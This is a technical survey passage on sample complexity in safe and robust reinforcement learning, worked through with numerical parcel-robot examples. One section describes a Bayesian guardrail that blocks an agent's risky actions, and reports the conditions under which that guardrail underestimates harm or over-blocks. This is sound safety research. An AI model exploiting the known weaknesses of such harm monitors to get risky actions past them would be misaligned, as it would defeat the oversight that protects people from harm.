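Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, ask how much data a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best safe one. Their learner practises in a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state, and only the finished policy has to be safe. If that policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the learner needs on the order of

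SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. That is the optimal rate for an MDP with no safety limit at all. If the policy must not exceed the limit, the number rises to order

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

and Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithms. The table gives both numbers for the parcel robot with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest possible margin is 100.

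| Margin ζ | Samples if small violations are allowed | Samples if none are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 million | 32 million |
| 50 | 32 million | 128 million |
| 10 | 32 million | 3.2 billion |
| 1 | 32 million | 320 billion |

Requiring zero violation therefore multiplies the data by (100/ζ)². A margin of a tenth of the maximum makes learning 100 times as expensive.

Vaswani and colleagues explain the effect with a choice between two actions. Suppose a fast route earns 100 but exceeds the cost limit by ζ, while a slow route earns nothing and stays below the limit by ζ. The best safe policy takes each route half the time and earns 50 on average. If the robot overestimates the slow route's cost by 1 and gets everything else right, it takes the slow route more often than it needs to. With ζ = 10, it takes the slow route 52.6 percent of the time and earns 2.6 less than the best safe policy.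 With ζ = 2, the same error makes it take the slow route two thirds of the time and earn 16.7 less.

A narrow margin thus turns a small error about costs into a large loss of reward. To keep the loss below ε, the robot has to know the costs to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ, which is 0.1 for ε = 1 and ζ = 10. If small violations are acceptable, knowing the costs to within about 1 is enough, which takes about a hundredth of the data because the data needed grows with the square of the accuracy.

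The algorithm that achieves both rates subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of safety cost. It estimates the transition probabilities from its samples and finds the best policy under the current penalty. If that policy's safety cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises the penalty, and otherwise it lowers it. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of the policies it found. The two versions of the algorithm differ mainly in the limit they aim for, which is slightly looser than b if small violations are allowed and slightly tighter if they are not.

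Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that a robot can do as well without a simulator as with one. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are allowed and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if none are. For H = 20, ε = 1 and a margin of ζ = 2, these are 256,000 and 25.6 million episodes. The first bound matches the lower bound for learning without a safety limit. For the second, Liu and colleagues cite the lower bound for learning with a simulator in discounted MDPs, replacing 1/(1 − γ) with the horizon H. The factor 1/ζ² also appears in a bound for learners that maximise their long-run average reward, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025).

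The robot in Liu and colleagues' model can still break the limit while it learns. Their guarantee bounds the total excess over all episodes, and an episode below the limit can offset one above it. That may be acceptable for a limit on energy use but not for one on collisions.

### Safe in every episode, at almost no extra cost?

The title of Huang, Yang and Liang's *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) seems to contradict these results. Their robot explores without seeing any rewards and must keep its expected cost below the limit in every episode. Afterwards it receives a reward function and possibly a new safety limit, and must produce a safe and nearly optimal policy without exploring further.

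The robot starts with a baseline policy whose cost is below the limit by a known slack κ. Exploration then works as follows:

1. The robot runs the baseline until its model of the building predicts the baseline's cost accurately.
2. It then considers every policy whose predicted cost, plus an allowance for errors in the model, is within the limit.
3. It runs the policy about which its model is most uncertain, and updates the model.
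4. It stops when the model is accurate enough for every policy that it may run.

The finished policy may differ from all of these, so the robot also has to learn about policies it was never allowed to follow all the time. It can do this because the limit applies to expected cost, so it may follow a risky policy with a small probability and the baseline otherwise, as long as the average stays within the limit. Huang and colleagues show that a model that is accurate for such mixtures is also fairly accurate for the risky policy itself, with an error larger by a factor of order 1/margin. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so staying safe multiplies it by a factor of order 1/margin².

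The table applies their upper bounds to the parcel robot with 20 steps per episode. Total rewards and costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the target error is 0.05. The table counts episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last row assumes that the new limit has the same margin as the old one.

| Requirement | Margin 0.5, slack 0.25 | Margin 0.1, slack 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 2 million | 2 million |
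| Safe exploration | 8.5 million | 410 million |
| Safe exploration and a safe finished policy | 33 million | 21 billion |

"Nearly no additional" therefore means that safety doesn't change how fast the required data grows as the target error shrinks. Huang and colleagues assume that the margin stays above a fixed positive number, so they treat the resulting factor as a constant. Vaswani and colleagues' bounds grow as 1/ε² whether or not violations are allowed, but they include the margin explicitly. The two results agree once both include it. Huang and colleagues' baseline is also higher, because their robot prepares for every possible reward. Even without a safety limit, it needs eight times the 256,000 episodes that are enough for a single known reward.

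Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, that learns with a known reward and stays safe in every episode. Its regret over N episodes is of order H²√(S³AN)/κ. Caution therefore multiplies regret by 1/κ, whereas in conservative bandits it only adds a fixed amount. The difference probably comes from how close the best policy is to the limit. In the bandit problem, the best route adds to the budget, so the constraint stops mattering once the robot has found it. Under a separate cost limit, the best policy usually lies right at the limit, so any remaining uncertainty about costs forces the robot to hold back in every episode.

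Some factor of 1/ζ in the regret looks unavoidable. The usual conversion from regret to sample complexity picks a policy at random from the run, and if every policy the robot uses is safe, that one is too. A regret bound of order √N without the factor would therefore give a safe, nearly optimal policy from less data than Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound allows. This argument assumes that their lower bound still holds when the robot knows a safe baseline, which they do not show.

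### Robots with continuous states

These counts grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for a robot whose position and speed can take any value. Two algorithms from 2026 have guarantees for that case, and both research groups also tested theirs on real robots.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a cautious policy learned from old data or in a simulator. Before each action, the robot adds its cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took the action and then handed control to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. The robot plans its experiments in a learned model where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, which encourages it to look for better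 behaviour that doesn't trigger the handover.

Wendl and colleagues also bound the total regret while the robot learns. They contrast this bound with earlier guarantees that covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during learning. Their proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every model the robot considers plausible at the start. It also assumes known limits on how abruptly the robot's motion can change.

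The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty, and this penalty can be very large. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, four numbers describe the robot's state, costs are at most 1 per step and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a confidence width of 3, the theorem's penalty is about 8,900 per unit of uncertainty. A total uncertainty of 0.01 over an episode then adds 89 to the estimated cost, when the highest possible cost is 100.

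In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize existing methods for such excessive conservatism. Their robot draws possible models at random and accepts a policy only if it stays within a slightly tightened safety limit in all of them. The robot experiments only when the policy that looks best would teach it too little. They prove that if the robot starts with a policy that is safe by some margin under every admissible model, it stays safe throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes.

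The guarantee holds only if at least one of the sampled models is close to the truth. With plausible settings, the formula from Vignola and colleagues requires about 66,000 models if two numbers describe the state and 1.5 billion if four do. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that uses fewer.

### A guardrail that trusts the most alarming theory

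Sometimes the designer has no safe policy to fall back on, only a list of theories about what might cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail for this case that blocks any action the agent proposes if the risk of harm is too high.

The guardrail assigns each theory a probability and updates it with every observation. It selects which theories to keep by the same rule as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, so it keeps more of them when α is smaller. It blocks an action if any of the kept theories assigns that action a probability of harm above a threshold C.

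If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk of any action at any step. This holds even if the agent's own choices determine what it observes. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues show that a single theory is eventually enough to bound the risk: the one with the highest product of its probability and the harm it predicts. They don't say how much data that takes.

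They tested the guardrail on a bandit problem in which the agent has ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule determines which features add to the reward. There are 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts 25 steps, or ends sooner if the guardrail blocks every action.

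Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action even when the threshold C was lenient, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. The agent often died when α was close to 1, because the guardrail seldom blocked anything. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages the risk over all theories, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. With a guardrail that used the true rule, the agent almost never died when C was small enough.

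The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range, because a guarantee that holds with 90 percent probability requires α to be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. With large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50 percent. The threshold also matters, because an agent that takes a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 percent chance of dying.

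Nobody has bounded how much reward such a guardrail can lose. Suppose a theory with a probability of 1 percent gives a new route a 50 percent chance of causing harm, and all the other theories give it no chance. The average risk is 0.5 percent, but a guardrail with a 5 percent threshold blocks the route if it keeps this theory. The robot then can't learn from trying the route, so the block is permanent unless its other experiences count against the theory. If the route would earn 0.9 per step and the best permitted one earns 0.5, the robot loses 400,000 in reward over a million steps.

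A conservative bandit learner avoids this because its budget allows a few bad experiments. The guardrail evaluates each action separately, which makes sense if even one harmful action is unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues list a bound on over-caution as an open problem. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, so that the guardrail gets evidence about actions it would otherwise keep blocking.

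## How much more data does planning for the worst case need?

A designer can also build caution into the robot's plan. Suppose the parcel robot practises in a simulator and then works in a building that differs slightly from it. A robust Markov decision process describes this situation. Its nominal model gives the probabilities of the next state in the simulator. For each state and action, the true probabilities may be any distribution within a stated distance σ of the nominal one (statisticians call this set of distributions a credal set). A policy's robust value is its expected discounted reward in the worst building that these limits allow. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for a worst case, but its own beliefs determine which worlds it considers, whereas here the designer fixes the set in advance.

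Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study how many samples a learner needs to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. The learner can sample any action in any state of the simulator. It uses the samples to estimate the nominal probabilities, then computes the best policy for the worst case around its estimates. They found that the number of samples needed depends on how the designer measures distance from the nominal probabilities.

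### Two ways to measure distance

Total-variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a door lets the robot into the office nine times in ten and otherwise sticks. With σ = 0.05, an opponent who wants the robot to fail can move 5 percentage points of probability from the office to any other state, such as the stairwell, even if the door never leads there in the simulator.

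Chi-squared distance squares each change in probability, divides it by the nominal probability and adds up the results. An outcome with a nominal probability of zero must stay at zero, because any change would make the distance infinite. But the opponent can make a rare outcome many times more likely. With σ = 1, it can raise the probability of an accident from a nominal 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

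Ordinary learning, as before, needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, or 32 million for the parcel robot with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. For total variation, Shi and colleagues prove that robust learning needs on the order of

SA/((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, σ} · ε²)

with matching upper and lower bounds up to logarithms when ε is small enough. This is never more than the ordinary number. For chi-squared distance, SA(1 + σ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples are enough, and if σ is at least (1 − γ)/4, any learner needs on the order of

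σSA/(min{1, (1 − γ)⁴(1 + σ)⁴} · ε²)

The table applies the robust formulas to the same case, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| σ | Total variation | Chi-squared, at least | Chi-squared, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 million | 31 million | 3.2 billion |
| 0.1 | 3.2 million | 220 million | 3.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 640,000 | 320 million | 4.8 billion |
| 1 | 0 | 200 million | 6.4 billion |
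| 10 | – | 2.2 million | 35 billion |

At a total-variation distance of 1, every distribution is allowed, so there is nothing to learn from the simulator. Larger distances are impossible.

σ means different things in the two columns, but the size of the sets does not explain the gap in sample counts. Every distribution within a chi-squared distance of 0.04 is also within a total-variation distance of 0.1, yet the smaller chi-squared set needs at least 109 million samples, compared with 3.2 million for the total-variation set.

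When σ is close to 1, the two chi-squared bounds differ only by a constant, so the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) over ordinary learning is unavoidable. At σ = 10, the number of samples needed could be below that for ordinary learning or a thousand times above it. For total variation, the best upper bound before Shi and colleagues' work was inflated by the method of proof. It was of order S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is 25.6 billion samples here. At σ = 0.1, that is 8,000 times as many as needed.

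### Less data, but a shorter horizon

Learning takes less data under total variation because the opponent can send the robot to the worst state with probability σ at every step, so a good position keeps its advantage for only about 1/σ steps. Shi and colleagues prove that the robust values of any two states differ by at most 1/(γ · max{1 − γ, σ}). With σ = 0.1, that is about 10, compared with about 100 in ordinary planning, so a wrong estimate of where an action leads does less harm.

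The saving depends on measuring error in absolute units. An error of 1 is 1 percent of a range of 100 but 10 percent of a range of 10. For an error of 1 percent of the range in both cases, the robust learner needs 320 million samples, ten times as many as the ordinary learner.

The same effect can reduce the reward the robot earns. Suppose every move in the simulator succeeds and a fall down the stairs is worth 0 forever. Planning with σ = 0.1 is then the same as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.891, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 9. Suppose also that the robot can either earn 0.5 per step from now on or spend 20 steps without reward to reach a job that earns 1 per step. Under the robust plan, these options are worth 4.6 and 0.9, so the robot takes the first. If the simulator is accurate, they are actually worth 50 and 82, and the robot gives up 39 percent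 of the available value, a loss that sample complexity does not include.

### Why rare events are expensive

For chi-squared distance, the worst-case value of an action is roughly its average value minus √σ times the standard deviation of the next state's value, though the exact formula also caps high values. The standard deviation depends on the square root of a rare event's probability, so when that probability is near zero, a small change in it can change the standard deviation a lot.

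To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose the robot earns 1 per step until it falls down the stairs. If it has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step, its value is about 50, and changing that chance by 0.0004 changes the value by about 1.

- An ordinary learner has to estimate a nominal chance of 0.01 to within 0.0004. That takes about 62,500 trials.
- With a chi-squared distance of 1, a nominal chance of only 0.0001 already produces a worst-case chance of about 0.01. To know the worst-case chance to within 0.0004, the learner has to know the nominal chance to within about 0.000008. That takes about 1.6 million trials.

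The second number is about 25 times the first, and the ratio grows in proportion to the effective horizon. Total variation does not have this sensitivity. With σ = 0.01, nominal chances of 0.0001 and 0.0004 become worst-case chances of 0.0101 and 0.0104, so the learner hardly needs to tell the two cases apart. With a chi-squared distance of 1, the same nominal chances become about 0.01 and 0.02.

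### Other distances and long-run averages

A third common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, gave the first finite bound for a robust learner that doesn't build a model of the environment. It is of order

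SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²p⁶δ⁴)

where δ is the allowed divergence and p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With p = δ = 0.1, the parcel robot would need 3.2 × 10^21 samples, or about 100 million years at a million samples per second.

Much of this looks like an artifact of the analysis. Halving δ multiplies the bound by 16, even though it brings the problem closer to ordinary learning. If δ is small enough, a learner can ignore the uncertainty and still find a nearly optimal robust policy. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) also lists later KL bounds that grow with the fourth power of the effective horizon instead of the fifth.

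Chen, Wang and Si's own results concern a robot that runs indefinitely and counts a reward next year as much as a reward today. The designer judges it by its average reward per step in the worst building. They give the first bound on the data this takes, for KL divergence and a family of distances that includes chi-squared. The bound is of order SA · t²/ε², where t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the robot's position no longer depends much on where it started. Without the robustness requirement, the rate is SA · t/ε². If t is 50 and the target error is 0.01 per step, the requirement raises the number of samples from 16 million to 800 million. They show that the dependence on S, A and ε is optimal, but whether the second factor of t is necessary remains open.

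The bound holds only if the uncertainty radius is small. If it is too large, the opponent can split the building into parts with no way between them, and the equations that define the best average reward no longer hold. The nominal building must also mix under every policy. The stairwell fails this condition, because a robot that starts at the bottom stays there. One of the two algorithms adds an "anchoring" state, to which the robot jumps with a small probability after every action. This keeps every possible building well connected. Neither algorithm requires the mixing time as an input.

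### Practice that never shows the worst case

The results so far assume that the learner can sample any state. A robot that practises in a real training building can sample only the states it can reach there. This restriction need not greatly increase the amount of data that ordinary learning needs, but Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that it can make robust learning impossible.

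The example has a good state, where each step earns 1, and a bad state, where each step earns 0. In the training building, a robot that starts in the good state stays there forever. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the robot doesn't know which. With a total-variation distance of ρ, the worst building sends the robot from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ. So the robot needs a plan for the bad state, but practice gives it no information about which action to choose there.

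Suppose the two probabilities of getting back are 0.9 and 0.1, ρ is 0.1 and an episode has three steps. A wrong choice then lowers the robust value by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The robot can only guess, as at the two doors. Its expected regret in one of the two possible buildings is therefore at least 0.04 per episode, or 40,000 over a million episodes. For episodes of H steps, Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ρH per episode.

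The robot loses no reward during training, unlike at the two doors. The regret measures how much worse its policy would do in the worst building. A learner with a simulator could place the robot in the bad state and find the better action after a few trials.

Making the bad state reachable isn't enough if the robot rarely gets there. If each step in the training building's good state leads to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), where H is the episode length, a robot with 20-step episodes needs about a million steps in the good state for each visit to the bad one. Lu and colleagues also report an error in a 2022 paper in which Dong and co-authors claimed regret of order √K over K episodes when training can reach every state.

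Learning becomes possible again if the lowest optimal robust value of any state is 0. One way to meet this condition is a "fail state" that the robot can never leave and where it earns nothing. The opponent then always moves probability to a state worth 0, where the robot has no decisions to learn about. Lu and colleagues show that the worst-case value of the next state becomes 1 − ρ times the worst case over distributions that contain only outcomes the training building can produce, each at most 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training.

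Their algorithm is bold about what it has not yet learned and cautious about how the real building may differ. It estimates the training probabilities, plans for the worst case around them and adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. It needs on the order of

min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SA/ε²

episodes. For the parcel robot with H = 20 and ε = 1, that is 256,000 episodes if ρ is 0, as in ordinary learning, and 128,000 if ρ is 0.1. As with a simulator, more robustness means less data.

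Adding a fail state to a building that lacks one changes the problem. In the two-state example, the opponent would then send the robot to the fail state instead of the bad state, so the choice of action in the bad state would no longer matter. The robot could learn the best policy, but for a harsher worst case than the original. Assuming a fail state exists is natural where failure ends the process. Lu and colleagues apply the assumption to stock control, where a warehouse that falls too far behind on orders enters an emergency state.

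### Pessimism about a fixed record

Sometimes the robot can't practise and has only a record of past deliveries. Suppose one route has a true average reward of 0.5 and appears 10,000 times in the record. A hundred other routes have a true average of 0 and appear once each. The reward for a single trip has a standard deviation of 1, so the highest recorded reward among the hundred will typically be about 2.5. A robot that picks the route with the highest recorded average will almost certainly choose one of these and earn 0.5 less per trip on average than it could have.

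Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the same random errors determine both the estimates and the choice. They correct for it by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate. In the example, an allowance of 4.3 divided by the square root of the number of trips is enough for 99 percent confidence. The familiar route then scores about 0.46 and the luckiest of the others about −1.8, so the robot takes the familiar one. In an MDP, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts an allowance at each step. Algorithms that explore add the same kind of allowance as a bonus.

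The guarantee has a short proof for a single choice of route. Let b be the allowance for the best route, and suppose all the allowances are large enough.

1. The chosen route is worth at least its own score.
2. Its score is at least as high as the best route's score, since the robot chose it.
3. The best route's score is at most 2b below its true value.

The robot therefore loses at most 2b, or 0.086 in the example, no matter how little the record contains about the other routes. For MDPs, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the allowances along the path of the best policy. The record doesn't have to cover every state and action, but it must come from the environment where the robot will work.

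Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. It matches their upper bound up to factors of d and the horizon H. Some loss is therefore unavoidable when the data covers the best policy poorly, and pessimism keeps the loss close to that minimum.

### Is pessimism the only good choice?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that other rules are minimax optimal too. In their setting, a robot chooses among k routes, each with a fixed number of recorded trips. A pessimistic robot subtracts the allowance, a greedy one ignores it, and an optimistic one adds it. All three have a worst-case loss of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, where n is the number of trips on the least-tested route, and no algorithm can do better. For four routes and n =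 10,000, their bound on each rule's loss is about 0.23.

This is because a robot can lose as much by missing an opportunity as by taking a bad gamble, as with the storeroom whose reward it could never observe. If a well-tested route earns 0.5 and an almost untested one earns either 0 or 1, a pessimistic robot that stays on the tested route loses 0.5 when the other route earns 1, and an optimistic robot that switches loses 0.5 when it earns 0.

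The two results are compatible because they group problems differently. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trips on each route and let any route be the best, including the least-tested one. Jin and colleagues measure loss relative to how well the record covers the best policy. By that standard, the pessimistic robot's failure counts for little because nothing in the record showed that the untested route was good, while the optimistic robot's failure counts heavily because the record had plenty of evidence about the best route.

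Xiao and colleagues make this standard precise by dividing each algorithm's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best route's value from the record. The pessimistic rule's ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of trips, so the rule is close to optimal by this measure. The ratio can be arbitrarily larger for the greedy and optimistic rules.

Another proof shows that no algorithm is close to the best possible on every individual problem, because for any algorithm there is a problem on which some other minimax-optimal algorithm has a far smaller loss. The difference matters little when both losses are tiny. In the proof's example with 100 trips on each of two routes, they are below one in a trillion.

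Which rule does best depends on how the record was made. Pessimism works well if the record comes from a competent mentor who mostly took good routes, while optimism works well in the less common case where someone tested all the bad routes thoroughly and neglected the good ones. If five routes chosen at random from ten are very well tested and the others appear once each, pessimism has a better upper bound than optimism at least 99.6 percent of the time. With two routes, one of them well tested, the guarantee is only 50 percent. In simulations, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism did best on a larger share of problems when there were more routes.

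The possible regret from keeping to the familiar route also depends on that route's reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the familiar route earns 0.9, an untested route can add at most 0.1 and lose up to 0.9, so keeping to the familiar route limits the possible regret. If the familiar route earns 0.1, the untested route can add up to 0.9 and lose at most 0.1, but a pessimistic robot with almost no evidence about the untested route still won't take it.

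## What does it cost to learn with sets of probabilities?

In a robust decision process, the designer tells the robot which buildings to prepare for. A robot could instead start without this information and learn it while acting. Each of its hypotheses then gives a set of probability distributions for every action, and the world may follow any distribution in that set on any given day.

### Hypotheses with gaps in them

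A credal set is a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. It represents uncertainty that a single distribution can't capture. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this with Ellsberg's two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on the unknown urn less, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can explain this, because the probabilities of red and black add up to 1. But if the chance of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and people judge each bet by its worst case, a bet that pays $100 is worth $40 for either colour, compared with $50 for the known urn.

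Infra-Bayesianism, which Alexander Appel and Kosoy began publishing in 2020, is a theory of learning built on this rule. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward over a credal set, or a slightly more general object, and picks the policy with the highest such value.

The motivation for learning with sets of probabilities is that most guarantees for learning agents assume realizability, meaning the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would take far more computation than the agent has. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add the case of two agents that learn about each other. A strategy that does well against every strategy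 in a class may not belong to that class, so at least one agent may face an opponent it has not considered.

A wrong hypothesis class can mislead a learner for a long time. Suppose a lift works for one day, fails for two, works for four, fails for eight and so on. By the end of each long run, a robot that assumes a fixed chance of failure is about two thirds sure that the run will continue. The lift then does the opposite for twice as long. A hypothesis with a gap could specify that the ramp works nine times in ten and leave the lift's behaviour open. That hypothesis is true, and it gives the robot enough information to choose the ramp.

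### A game against nature

In Kosoy's model, the true hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions. At each step, the robot picks an action and "nature" picks any distribution from that action's set. The robot then observes an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a known reward for it. Nature's choice can change at every step and depend on the whole history.

Let V be the highest expected reward per step that the robot could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Its regret over T steps is VT minus its expected total reward. Kosoy accepts this weaker standard in order to assume less. When an agent faces an opponent, theorists usually compare its reward with that of the best fixed action in hindsight, which requires either few actions or rewards that vary regularly with the action. Kosoy's standard requires only that the sets vary regularly.

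One of Kosoy's examples has three possible outcomes. Suppose the robot sets a dial, and each parcel then arrives late, damaged or in perfect condition, with a reward of 1 only for perfect condition. The possible distributions form a triangle with one outcome at each corner. For each dial setting, the credal set is the part of a line through the triangle's centre that lies inside the triangle. Turning the dial turns the line, but the robot doesn't know the line's starting angle.

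The best setting makes the line parallel to the side opposite the "perfect" corner. Every distribution on the line then assigns probability 1/3 to a perfect delivery, so V is 1/3. If the setting is off by 10 degrees, the guarantee falls to 0.26, and if it is off by 30 degrees or more, the guarantee is 0.

Nature can lower the reward only by choosing points away from the centre, and these points reveal the line's angle. If nature always chooses the centre, the robot never learns the angle, but it earns 1/3 per step and has no regret.

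### Optimism about guarantees

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (short for imprecise UCB), uses this fact:

1. Among the hypotheses that remain, find the one with the highest guaranteed reward.
2. Repeat the best action for that hypothesis and keep track of the average outcome.
3. Once the average is precise enough to rule out a large part of the remaining hypotheses, discard those that do not fit it and return to step 1.

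If step 3 never comes, the average outcome roughly fits the optimistic hypothesis, so the robot earns about what that hypothesis guarantees. This is at least V, unless the robot has wrongly discarded the true hypothesis. If step 3 does come, the robot has narrowed its list substantially, which can happen on the order of d² times, up to logarithms, where d is the number of unknown parameters in a hypothesis. The regret bound is of order

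R · d² · m^(5/6) · √T / S

apart from logarithms and a term that does not grow with √T. Here m is the number of linear equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome.

S is roughly the sine of the smallest angle at which a hypothesis's line (or plane) crosses the edge of the region of possible average outcomes. Small estimation errors matter a great deal when the line is nearly tangent to that edge. For example, if the region is a disc of radius 1, a line at distance 1 from the centre touches it at one point, while a line at distance 0.99 cuts it in a chord of length 0.28. Shifting the line by 0.01 therefore moves the worst allowed outcome by 0.14. In the dial example, the line always meets a side at 30 degrees or more, so S is 1/2.

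R measures how unevenly the actions turn differences between hypotheses into differences between lines. On the dial, R is only 1.15, because each setting turns all the lines by the same angle. But if an action stretches the space of hypotheses a hundredfold in one direction, two hypotheses 5 degrees apart can give lines 83 degrees apart. The lines for the other 85 degrees of hypotheses then fall within the remaining 7 degrees, so the action barely distinguishes most hypotheses from one another.

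With d = 2 and m = 1, the formula gives a regret of about 9,200 for the dial over a million steps. Kosoy also proves a version with explicit constants for finitely many outcomes, and its bound is about 16 million. Regret can't exceed 333,000 over a million steps, so this bound only becomes informative after about six billion steps, or 185 years at one step per second.

Most of that wait is avoidable. Kosoy and Pathak note that a problem with finitely many actions reduces to an ordinary adversarial bandit, because the best fixed action earns at least its guaranteed reward. The robot could therefore run Exp3, a standard algorithm for such bandits, on 30 dial settings spaced 6 degrees apart. The textbook bound for Exp3, plus the loss from the gaps between settings, comes to about 47,000 over a million steps. This shortcut fails with many dials, because the number of combinations grows exponentially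 with the number of dials.

### Which dependences are unavoidable

Ordinary linear bandits, where the average reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, are a special case in which each hypothesis fixes the average outcome exactly. They already force regret of order d√T, so regret of that order doesn't come from using sets. Kosoy proves separate lower bounds for S and R.

For S, the hypotheses are planes that almost touch the edge of the region. The robot must find a direction close to a hidden one in D-dimensional space. If it picks a wrong direction, nature can respond with an outcome from which the robot learns little more than that the direction was wrong. When S is of order 1/T, regret is at least of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 when D = 21.

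For R, almost every action makes the hypotheses look alike, and only a tiny fraction of actions give a good guarantee. If the stretch factor is 10^11 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, Kosoy's formula implies that any algorithm's total loss over a million steps averages at least 113,000.

The table shows how the regret bound depends on each quantity, assuming that it grows as √T.

| Quantity | IUCB's upper bound | Any valid upper bound, at least |
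|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameters d | d² | d |
| Crossing angle S | 1/S | nearly 1/√S |
| Unevenness R | R | R^(1/3) |
| Equations m | m^(5/6) | unknown |

Some dependence on S and R is therefore unavoidable in general, but the exact powers are not known. The lower bounds for S and R also use regions with curved edges, so they don't settle the case of finitely many outcomes.

Kosoy and Pathak study a case where the set of actions and the set of average outcomes are both balls and rewards are linear. Over T steps, their simpler learner repeats each action for a fixed block of T^(2/3) steps, and its regret is also of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 over a million steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reduced this to √T, or 1,000, with a learner that ends a block as soon as the average outcome differs too much from its prediction. Both learners run in polynomial time, but replacing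 the ball of outcomes with a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent makes the problem NP-hard.

### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy look for a single quantity that determines whether a robot can learn any given class of such hypotheses. They start from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary models. Suppose the robot has a forecast for each action and picks an action at random, with probabilities it chooses. Some models predict nearly the same outcomes as the forecast for the actions the robot is likely to take, so its observations won't rule them out. The coefficient is the largest expected regret under any of these models when the robot chooses its probabilities to make that largest regret as small as possible. A tolerance ε determines how close to the forecast a model must be to be included.

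When a model is a set of distributions, a forecast fits it if the forecast is close to at least one distribution in the set. If the forecast gives a door a 0.9 chance of opening and the model allows any chance from 0.5 to 1, the forecast fits perfectly, even though the model also allows very different behaviour. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure the distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the model's set. They also calculate the robot's expected reward from the forecast instead of the model's worst case, and they replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, so that a model whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts for half.

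The resulting algorithm has regret of at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus the total amount by which its forecasts overstate the reward. The second term is necessary because a forecast can fit a true model and still be too high. For example, if a model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the forecast is 0.9, a robot that keeps getting 0.8 sees nothing that contradicts the model.

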